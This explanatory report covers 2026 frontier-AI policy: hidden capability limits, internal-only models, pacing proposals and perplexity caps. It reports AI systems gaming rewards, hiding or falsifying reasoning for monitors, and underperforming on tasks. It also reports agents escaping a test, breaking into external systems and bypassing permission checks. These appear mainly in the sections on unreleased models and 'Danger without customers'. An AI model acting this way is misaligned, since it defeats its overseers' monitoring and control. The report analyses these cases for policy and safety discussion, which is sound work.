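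The Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it unchanged, and asked for a narrower override and stronger federal powers. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, sent Senate leaders a similar demand. They wanted the government to set binding standards, independent auditors to check compliance, and states to remain free to add their own rules.

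The SAFE AI Act would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the Act's federal rules as "a floor – not a ceiling", with civil penalties for violations. The day before the outline came out, California published recommendations for safety standards set by the state rather than by companies. A federal law that overrode state rules could stop California from setting those standards. The Act's sponsors were still asking experts for comments in November, and any bill that this Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

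## Keeping AI research ability inside the company

Most government reviews and proposed laws deal with whether a developer may release a model. A developer can also release a model but keep one of its abilities for itself. Anthropic did this on June 9, 2026, when it limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help outsiders build frontier AI models. Its own staff kept using the same underlying model for that work.

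### The hidden limits on Fable 5

The limits covered requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic's examples were building the software for the first stage of training, linking many machines to train one model, and designing AI chips. Fable's filters for hacking and biology openly passed requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable itself would still answer requests about AI development, but less well. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's original system card: "these safeguards will not be visible to the user."

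Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt, by retraining a small part of the model, or with steering vectors, which push a network's internal activity in a chosen direction. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The Center for AI Safety described the hidden version as a redirect to a weaker model, but Anthropic introduced the redirect only afterwards. A user redirected to Opus 4.8 still gets that model's best answer, while the hidden version would have given the user an answer that Anthropic had deliberately made worse.

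*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) describes what this meant for a small developer. Ready trains ranking models for a travel app, work that only AI laboratories did a few years ago. If Claude gave bad advice, Ready could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden limit had taken effect. A travel app is far from Anthropic's examples, so Ready was probably not a target. But users could not have reported the filter's mistakes, because its limits were hidden. If the filter wrongly caught one request in 10,000, a third of the requests it caught would have been false alarms.

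The criticism began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, calling it "secret sabotage". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics also feared academics could no longer measure the model properly. A researcher testing Fable's skill at AI development might have unknowingly recorded the weakened version's score.

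Anthropic backed down late on June 10, the day after the launch and two days before the government's order took Fable offline. It apologized and said that flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it must be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one can be narrower, with fewer false alarms, and that it had wanted to launch quickly. The engineering problem is real, but Anthropic chose to hurry, and as a result its users would have received answers they could not trust.

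The company kept the limits but made them visible. It warned that users might see more false alarms. Its other visible filters had raised many false alarms at launch, including one when Understanding AI's writer asked "What is protein?"

### Safety or competition

In the revised system card, Anthropic gave safety as its reason. It was concerned about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards," though it admitted that it did not know how severe this risk was. *A Fable about the future of power*, in the newsletter Transformer, gives Anthropic's stated reason as national security, to keep foreign adversaries from eroding America's advantage. The two reasons call for different rules, since a limit aimed at foreign adversaries could exempt American developers. Anthropic mentioned no such exemption when it described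 Fable's limits.

Critics suspected that Anthropic mainly wanted to hinder its competitors. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, and the company called the limits "competitive use safeguards" in a heading in its system card. It had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch, so investors were about to judge its lead over rivals.

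According to Goldman, Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic, the leading laboratory, was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. The frontier would therefore keep advancing, and the imbalance of power would grow. This objection holds whatever the motive for the limits was. If the danger is the overall pace of AI progress, the leader's own research matters most, and the limits did not apply to it.

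Anthropic could answer that faster research is less dangerous at a careful company. That may be true, but Anthropic would be judging its own carefulness. Transformer mentions another possible defense, that a large lead makes an eventual pause more likely. This fits Anthropic's conditional promise to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead. Slowing its rivals could give Anthropic that lead, but it could also benefit from the lead without pausing.

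A sincere safety measure and an attempt to entrench power can look identical from outside, as one person quoted in Transformer observed. Anthropic's later conduct could help tell them apart.

| Question | Would suggest safety | Would suggest competition |
|---|---|---|
| Which requests does Anthropic block? | Work that speeds up frontier training | Also ordinary products that compete with its own |
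| Who gets exceptions? | Outside safety researchers and developers with strong safeguards | Business partners, whatever their safeguards |
| How does it treat its own research? | It accepts limits or delays there too | It uses the model freely |
| What does it do with a bigger lead? | It spends the time on safety work | It moves on to the next model |

The evidence so far is mixed. The examples of blocked work are narrow, which favors the safety explanation. But Anthropic reported using Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, extensively in its own research before the launch, and described no comparable limit on that use. Anthropic may well have had both motives, since the limits served both.

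### Why AI research is dual-use

A developer can at least try to tell a vaccine laboratory from someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Helpful and harmful AI research are harder to separate because one discovery often serves both purposes. In its system card, Anthropic describes an interpretability researcher, someone who studies what happens inside a network, asking the model to investigate a new way of steering. The model built the tools, ran the experiment and reported the results. Steering can help a safety team find and suppress dangerous behavior, but it was also one of the methods Anthropic had chosen for secretly making Fable worse.

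Training speed is a more general example. Anthropic asks its models to speed up the training of a small language model, and Mythos 5 sped it up about 70-fold on average. Claude Opus 4, released a year earlier, reached about 4-fold when Anthropic retested it on the same hardware. A small model is much easier to work on than a frontier one, so these figures do not mean that Anthropic trains Claude 70 times faster. Such a speedup can help a safety team test more ideas for making a model honest, but it can also help another team make the next model stronger.

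Filtering requests by subject helps only partly. Developers have to add Roland and colleagues' removable modules for virology and other risky subjects during the first stage of training, so safety researchers working on that method need the kind of software Anthropic listed. A better guide may be how much computing power the user has. A university group with a few dozen chips cannot turn good training code into a frontier model. It could publish the code, and someone with enough chips could then use it, but approving the group is still far less risky than approving a large rival.

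Models can also limit how much they help. When Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5 with its safeguards removed, the model showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, though Anthropic thought this did not significantly affect its conclusions. A model that covertly underperformed in safety research would in effect take over its developer's decision about what to restrict.

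### The debate over unreleased models

Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI now wonder whether their companies should offer their strongest models to outsiders at all. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, dated November 24, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely.

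The sources gave two main technical reasons. First, reinforcement learning makes models more capable, but it also makes them better at gaming their rewards, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behavior, but the most advanced internal models reportedly hide some of their reasoning or write a false version for the monitors.

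People inside and outside the companies have discussed three options:

- keep future frontier models for internal use only
- stop training new models
- sell narrower products in areas such as science and mathematics, without general access to the model behind them

OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. It said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

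The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't tell how many of their colleagues agree with them. Some of them think the control problems are fixable, while others want training to stop. But published evidence supports a milder version of their concern about hidden reasoning. In September, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic called this weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

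Several employees told Mills that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. That is hard to reconcile with a warning Fortune (2026) had quoted in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Executives may be worried and still continue because they also fear losing to a less careful rival.

Only the second option would limit what the companies do. The other two would prevent most misuse by customers, but the companies could keep using their strongest models to build stronger ones. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) compares the narrower products to the way both companies first deployed their most capable models.

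### Danger without customers

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. The incident involved no customer, jailbreak or release. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the agents had also breached OpenAI's internal systems, and researchers later discovered that the agents had built their own message board. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their own models about a week apart, and that both companies paused some tests to add monitoring.

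Smaller problems turn up in ordinary work. Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished Mythos 5 by its staff and found nine in which the model worked around a block instead of stopping. In one, the company's rules required two approvals for code written by an AI agent but only one for code written by a person. The model tried to record its code as the user's work, but a permission check stopped it.

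Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. In every such case the model was trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign that it had goals of its own. Even so, a million responses could include dozens of these cases. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behavior would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the summer's incidents.

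A company has more control over internal use than over customers' use. It can log everything and withdraw a model without breaking a promise to customers. But its staff give their agents access that no customer has, including to the code for the next model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was using Mythos 5 and a stronger unreleased model heavily for coding and generating data. If the company trains later models on such data, a fault in an internal model could spread to its successors before anyone outside the company has used any of these models.

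### What outsiders can find out

In a risk report, Anthropic revealed the stronger model, which it called Model 2 and had no plans to release. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to release. An outsider who learns only that a model is staying internal therefore cannot tell whether the developer thinks it is dangerous, unfinished or not worth selling.

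Outsiders often learn about internal models from their achievements. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", and two days later that an unreleased model had proved a Millennium Prize problem. These results show how capable the models are, but not how well the companies control them.

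Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not replace its research staff and had not doubled the pace of its AI progress, so the model stayed below the company's threshold for automated AI research. But the model had scored above the top human level on all but one of Anthropic's automated research tests, so those tests could no longer rule out that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic relied instead on its staff's experience with the model, the trend in the model's benchmark scores, and internal measurements of research speed, most of which it withheld "for competitive reasons".

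METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's ability. Relying partly on information from Anthropic, it concluded that the model probably could not fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. An earlier case shows why access to company information matters. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low. The evaluators had seen non-public material that most readers had not. Although their finding does not mean that the risk was high, it shows that a company's own assurance is not enough.

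California's law informs the state more than the public, because developers send their required summaries of internal-use risk to a state office.

### A lead that grows

Transformer argues that access to the best model is becoming a strategic asset, because the best current model is the key tool for building the next one. Suppose a company is 6 months ahead, and its private model lets its researchers work 1.5 times as fast as they could unaided, while its rivals' weaker tools let them work 1.2 times as fast. In a year the leader does 18 months' worth of research and the rivals do 14.4, so the lead grows from 6 months of work to 9.6. If everyone had the same tool, the lead would stay at 6.

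Fable's limits matter less to OpenAI, which has strong models of its own, than to a startup or a university, because only the gap between the company's tools and an outsider's tools counts. Keeping every frontier model internal would widen that gap for all outsiders. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, told his followers that concentrating these abilities slows science and is bad for humanity overall. The secrecy also harmed the case for AI safety. Ball wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly, and people who believe that will be slower to heed a real warning.

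Transformer argues that the debate about Anthropic's motives distracts from the question of who should decide, but acknowledges that the alternatives are not obviously better. A government could force a company to sell its best research tool to competitors, but the least careful of them would get it too. A fairer rule would also restrict the developer, such as a waiting period before any company could use a new model to build its successor. This would slow the leader as well as its rivals, so the leader's motives would matter much less.

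## Proposals to slow frontier development

Anthropic adopted a short waiting period of this kind on November 30, 2026. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued throughout the autumn that the whole industry should slow down, which he calls pacing the frontier. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability level arrives, in one country or worldwide. A pacing rule therefore restricts the rate of progress regardless of what the models are good at.

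### From an option to a plan

On June 4, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on AI systems that take over designing and training their successors. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the report's main conclusion that "if it were possible to effectively slow the development of this technology," doing so would probably be good.

The report then explained why a pause might not be possible. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic thought this would be harder than past arms control because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. A laboratory that secretly kept going could also take the lead. Missile treaties took decades to build, and Anthropic did not think the world had that long.

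Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) read the report as a call for laboratories to slow down or pause, which is stronger than the sentence Goldstein quotes. It also noted that the report came only days after Anthropic filed for a stock market listing, reportedly at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Later that month, Amodei proposed mandatory testing of frontier models and added that governments might eventually need even more aggressive rules, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

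By September, Amodei had dropped the condition. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, progress had become much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet. He gave no calculation for that forecast.

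Amodei thinks the pause proposed in a 2023 open letter made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Current models deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers now have something to study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it to work on alignment.

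Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the essay within hours. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed, and the US government then called the idea a hoax.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's plan has three steps. The first is for a frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its safety promises and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

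Any promise to slow down depends on some form of outside inspection. Nobody outside Anthropic can see whether its researchers used a new model on day 9 of a 14-day wait. An evaluator who can inspect the company's computing jobs could find out. Amodei compares this arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, noting that he has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the people at the next desk will eventually apply for jobs like theirs, while equal salaries would probably be funded by the industry's own backers. He expects the evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen,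 the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse, more than bank supervisors.

Amodei has since asked for a law requiring embedded evaluators, which answers the first objection but not the second. Paying the evaluators from a public levy on developers would help, though their salaries would still have to compete with Anthropic's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by late November.

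### Agreement among democracies

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The obvious difficulty is antitrust law, which generally bars American companies from agreeing with competitors to restrict what they produce. A pact to postpone better models could look like such an agreement, even if every signatory was worried about safety.

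A law imposing the delay would avoid the problem because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. Without such a law, each company could make its own promise based on a common standard. Kaplan describes OpenAI's proposal for industry limits as something laboratories could adopt individually. Separate promises are probably legally safer than a contract, but a company can drop its own promise more easily, as Anthropic did with its scaling policy in February.

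### China and the argument against stopping

The third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent possible. Amodei wants the United States to work with China on AI safety while keeping its chip export controls. He welcomed the White House's moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it would not limit which models either country trains.

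Anthropic did not mention China in its June report. Goldstein called China perhaps the greatest barrier the company had left out, since a worldwide pause is impossible without Beijing. He suspects that China's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to weaken the American advantage. Chinese officials have reason to be suspicious too, because under Amodei's plan they would cooperate on slowing down while the United States denies them the chips they need to catch up.

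Chips may also offer the best way to verify compliance. A training run is easy to hide, but inspectors could in principle track large collections of chips, because a few companies design most advanced AI chips and TSMC of Taiwan makes most of them. Goldstein thinks a pause would be unenforceable without such physical checks. However, the checks will miss more as developers learn to train frontier models with less computing. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models already needed less computing than the threshold in California's law.

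Amodei opposes a complete stop, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable." He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. The first reason is the replaceability claim applied to countries, and it depends on the same facts about lead time.

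Amodei's plan to slow development would be difficult to carry out. He wants an extra year or two, but he also says that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, according to Parekh. If American laboratories are a year away from a critical level of capability and work at half speed, they reach it in two years, which gains the extra year. Chinese laboratories that start 6 to 12 months behind and do not slow down reach it in 18 to 24 months, so they arrive first or at the same time.

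The plan can still work if Chinese developers slow down too. They might do so because they agree to, run short of chips, or have fewer new American models to learn from. Amodei's second and third steps are therefore harder to separate than they appear in his numbered list. A year-long slowdown probably requires Chinese developers to slow down as well, though one of a few weeks does not.

### What Anthropic has done and what it wants from law

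Part 2 of the essay proposes rules for companies at or near the frontier and describes what Anthropic is already doing. Parekh gives the details and cites Reuters for the length of the legal waiting period.

| Subject | Anthropic's own step | What Amodei wants in law |
|---|---|---|
| Using a new model to improve the next | A 14-day wait | A wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Training | Next pretraining run delayed from November to January or later | No training or deployment past a capability threshold without matching gains in safety |
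| Release | No general release of new frontier models until misuse filters improve | Testing by government or licensed outsiders, who can block a release or internal training |
| Outside scrutiny | Embedded evaluators | Embedded evaluators at every frontier company |

He also wants companies to assess a frontier model's risks whenever they start training it or using it internally. Existing laws mostly require less, and none lets a tester halt training. Anthropic calls its own steps experiments, so it has not promised to keep them.

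The 14-day waiting period delays a company's research by less than 14 days, because researchers can still use the previous model while they wait for the new one. Suppose they work 1.6 times as fast with the previous model as they would unaided, and would work twice as fast as unaided with the new one. During the wait, they work at 80% of the speed the new model would allow, so they lose 20% of the 14 days, or 2.8 days. A 90-day wait would delay them by 18 days.

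But the rule delays a company more as models improve. If a new model made research ten times as fast as the old one did, the company would lose 90% of the 14-day wait, or 12.6 days. The rule therefore slows research only a little while AI is a helpful assistant, but a great deal once each model can quickly build a much better one, which is the situation Amodei intends it for. He calls the 14 days a first small step.

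Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer to wait up to 14 days per generation absurdly small. He imagines that Claude reaches a decisive level of capability six generations after self-improvement takes off. The waits would then add at most 84 days. At the legal lengths, they would add between 360 and 540 days, which approaches the year or two that Amodei wanted in September.

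The pretraining delay is more substantial. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve alignment and secure its model weights. Amodei says no incident caused the delay. Six weeks is roughly a tenth to a quarter of the lead over China that he describes, and a larger share of the gap between rival American companies.

Delaying Anthropic's next pretraining run does not halt progress, because the company can use its unreleased November model for research once any waiting period ends. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that a chart the company published in December shows three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

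Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier. This may matter more than either delay, because those staff will stop speeding up new models and start working on the problems the delays are meant to solve. Investors did not seem alarmed, as the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, although one day's price is poor evidence of what the measures will cost.

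### How to measure the pace

A legal limit on AI progress requires a measure of progress, and OpenAI proposed one on November 22. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts data. Researchers used the same measure to check that Evo 2 had not learned to model viruses. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks better prediction of text is the main source of new abilities.

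Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens, so a lower loss means better predictions. GPT-4o's loss on OpenAI's private code was about 0.904, equivalent to assigning each correct token a probability of about 40%. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to 50%.

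Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities when their loss reaches around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones. He also expects current ways of checking alignment to get worse as models become more aware of their training and testing. He therefore proposes that developers adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross one until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning.

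*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzed OpenAI's figures for METR and found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve could be an artifact of the measurement, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

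Loss misses much of what makes a model capable. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the figures Anthropic used to show this. The index in the last column combines results from many tests of ability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the difference in ability comes from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher.

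Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki, adds two drawbacks. A company can shift the number by changing its training mix or the format of the test. A cap would also push developers toward reinforcement learning, which may be a more dangerous way to improve models because it can teach them to game their rewards.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does. If a word carries a total loss of 1.8, splitting it into two tokens gives 0.9 per token and splitting it into three gives 0.6, although the model has predicted the word no better. Measuring loss per character would remove that effect. The companies also use their own code as test text, so for now outsiders can compare only how steeply each company's loss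 curve falls.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think a neutral party could easily build a shared test set. They worry more about cheating and about research progress that builds up unused. A model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, and so meet the limit, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. If a limit holds for six months while research continues, a company can add all six months of improvements to its next model at once, or a thief can steal them.

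They still favor the limit, because a delay followed by some catching up is better than no delay unless the later burst of progress does more damage than the delay prevented. They would also prefer to restrict research on better training methods, but that would be much harder to enforce because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can monitor research.

Anthropic wants to combine several measures and share data with OpenAI and others. The candidate measures are overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In September, Anthropic had also published measurements of how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Figures on computing power would help check whether a company that says it is slowing down is doing so, because computing moved away from capability research should appear under another use.

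The speed of research is the most direct measure of the pace of development, but one of the hardest to estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

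Anthropic's policy sets a danger threshold at almost the same number, and its promises to delay a "highly capable" model depend partly on that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Anthropic told prospective investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The estimate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which is too wide a range to show whether progress has doubled, so for now the company can defend saying either that it has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't.

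### Those who want a halt and those who want no slowing

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace. He wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Häggström, who also wants a halt, compares the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but revised that figure to 85 after reading the second.

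Häggström and Amodei disagree partly about whether anyone knows at what level AI capabilities become dangerous. Slowing down gives developers time to react if they can recognize that level as they approach it, but if they cannot, only stopping is safe. Pachocki's remark that he does not know which abilities to expect supports Häggström. But Häggström's comparison to a single car approaching a cliff does not address Amodei's main objection to stopping, which is that others would continue developing AI.

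Some people doubt that there is an emergency. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) is skeptical of self-improving AI. He wrote in September, before OpenAI released its loss figures and METR released its estimate. Both are evidence that AI research has sped up, although a doubling is far from an explosion. If Naam is right, developers would lose very little from a waiting period, because each new model would hardly speed up work on the next. They would lose much more from a cap on capability.

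Huang's opposition is partly about China and open-source AI. Parekh (2026), in a follow-up also titled *AI*, describes a year-long fight between Huang and Amodei over both. Nvidia sells the chips that frontier developers use and wants to sell more of them in China, so it would lose business under much of Amodei's plan. The proposals also face resistance in Congress, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception for them outside Anthropic.

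Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but objects that each part of the September plan would benefit Anthropic, which was then leading the race. He notes that the company was not worried enough to delay its stock market listing. He would rather see regulators use their existing powers, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

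An equal waiting period for everyone tends to preserve the existing order, which benefits whoever is ahead, even though it slows the leader too. Anthropic's voluntary steps weaken Karpf's objection somewhat, since rivals do not have to match them. The objection is strongest against the thresholds and tests, where small technical choices could favor one company's methods, and this is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules.

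### A speed limit in California

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

SB 27 would apply to a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. From April 1, 2027, such a developer could devote only a set percentage of its computing to frontier research and would have to wait before using a new model to automate that research.

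A waiting period achieves least when a company's older models are nearly as useful as its newest, but the cap on computing would still work then. The cap covers training runs, experiments and AI agents. A company could get around part of it by finding methods that need less computing.

The waiting period would start from the developer's last change to the model's weights, so the developer could not do most of the training, wait out the period, and then make the model stronger. During the wait, the developer could test the model, use it for safety and security work, and sell access to it. If another AI company bought access, its researchers might be able to use the model before the developer's own researchers could.

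Amodei wants a federal law that sets minimum rules and lets states add stricter ones like these. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but President Trump, who signed the voluntary Accord in September, can still veto what they pass.
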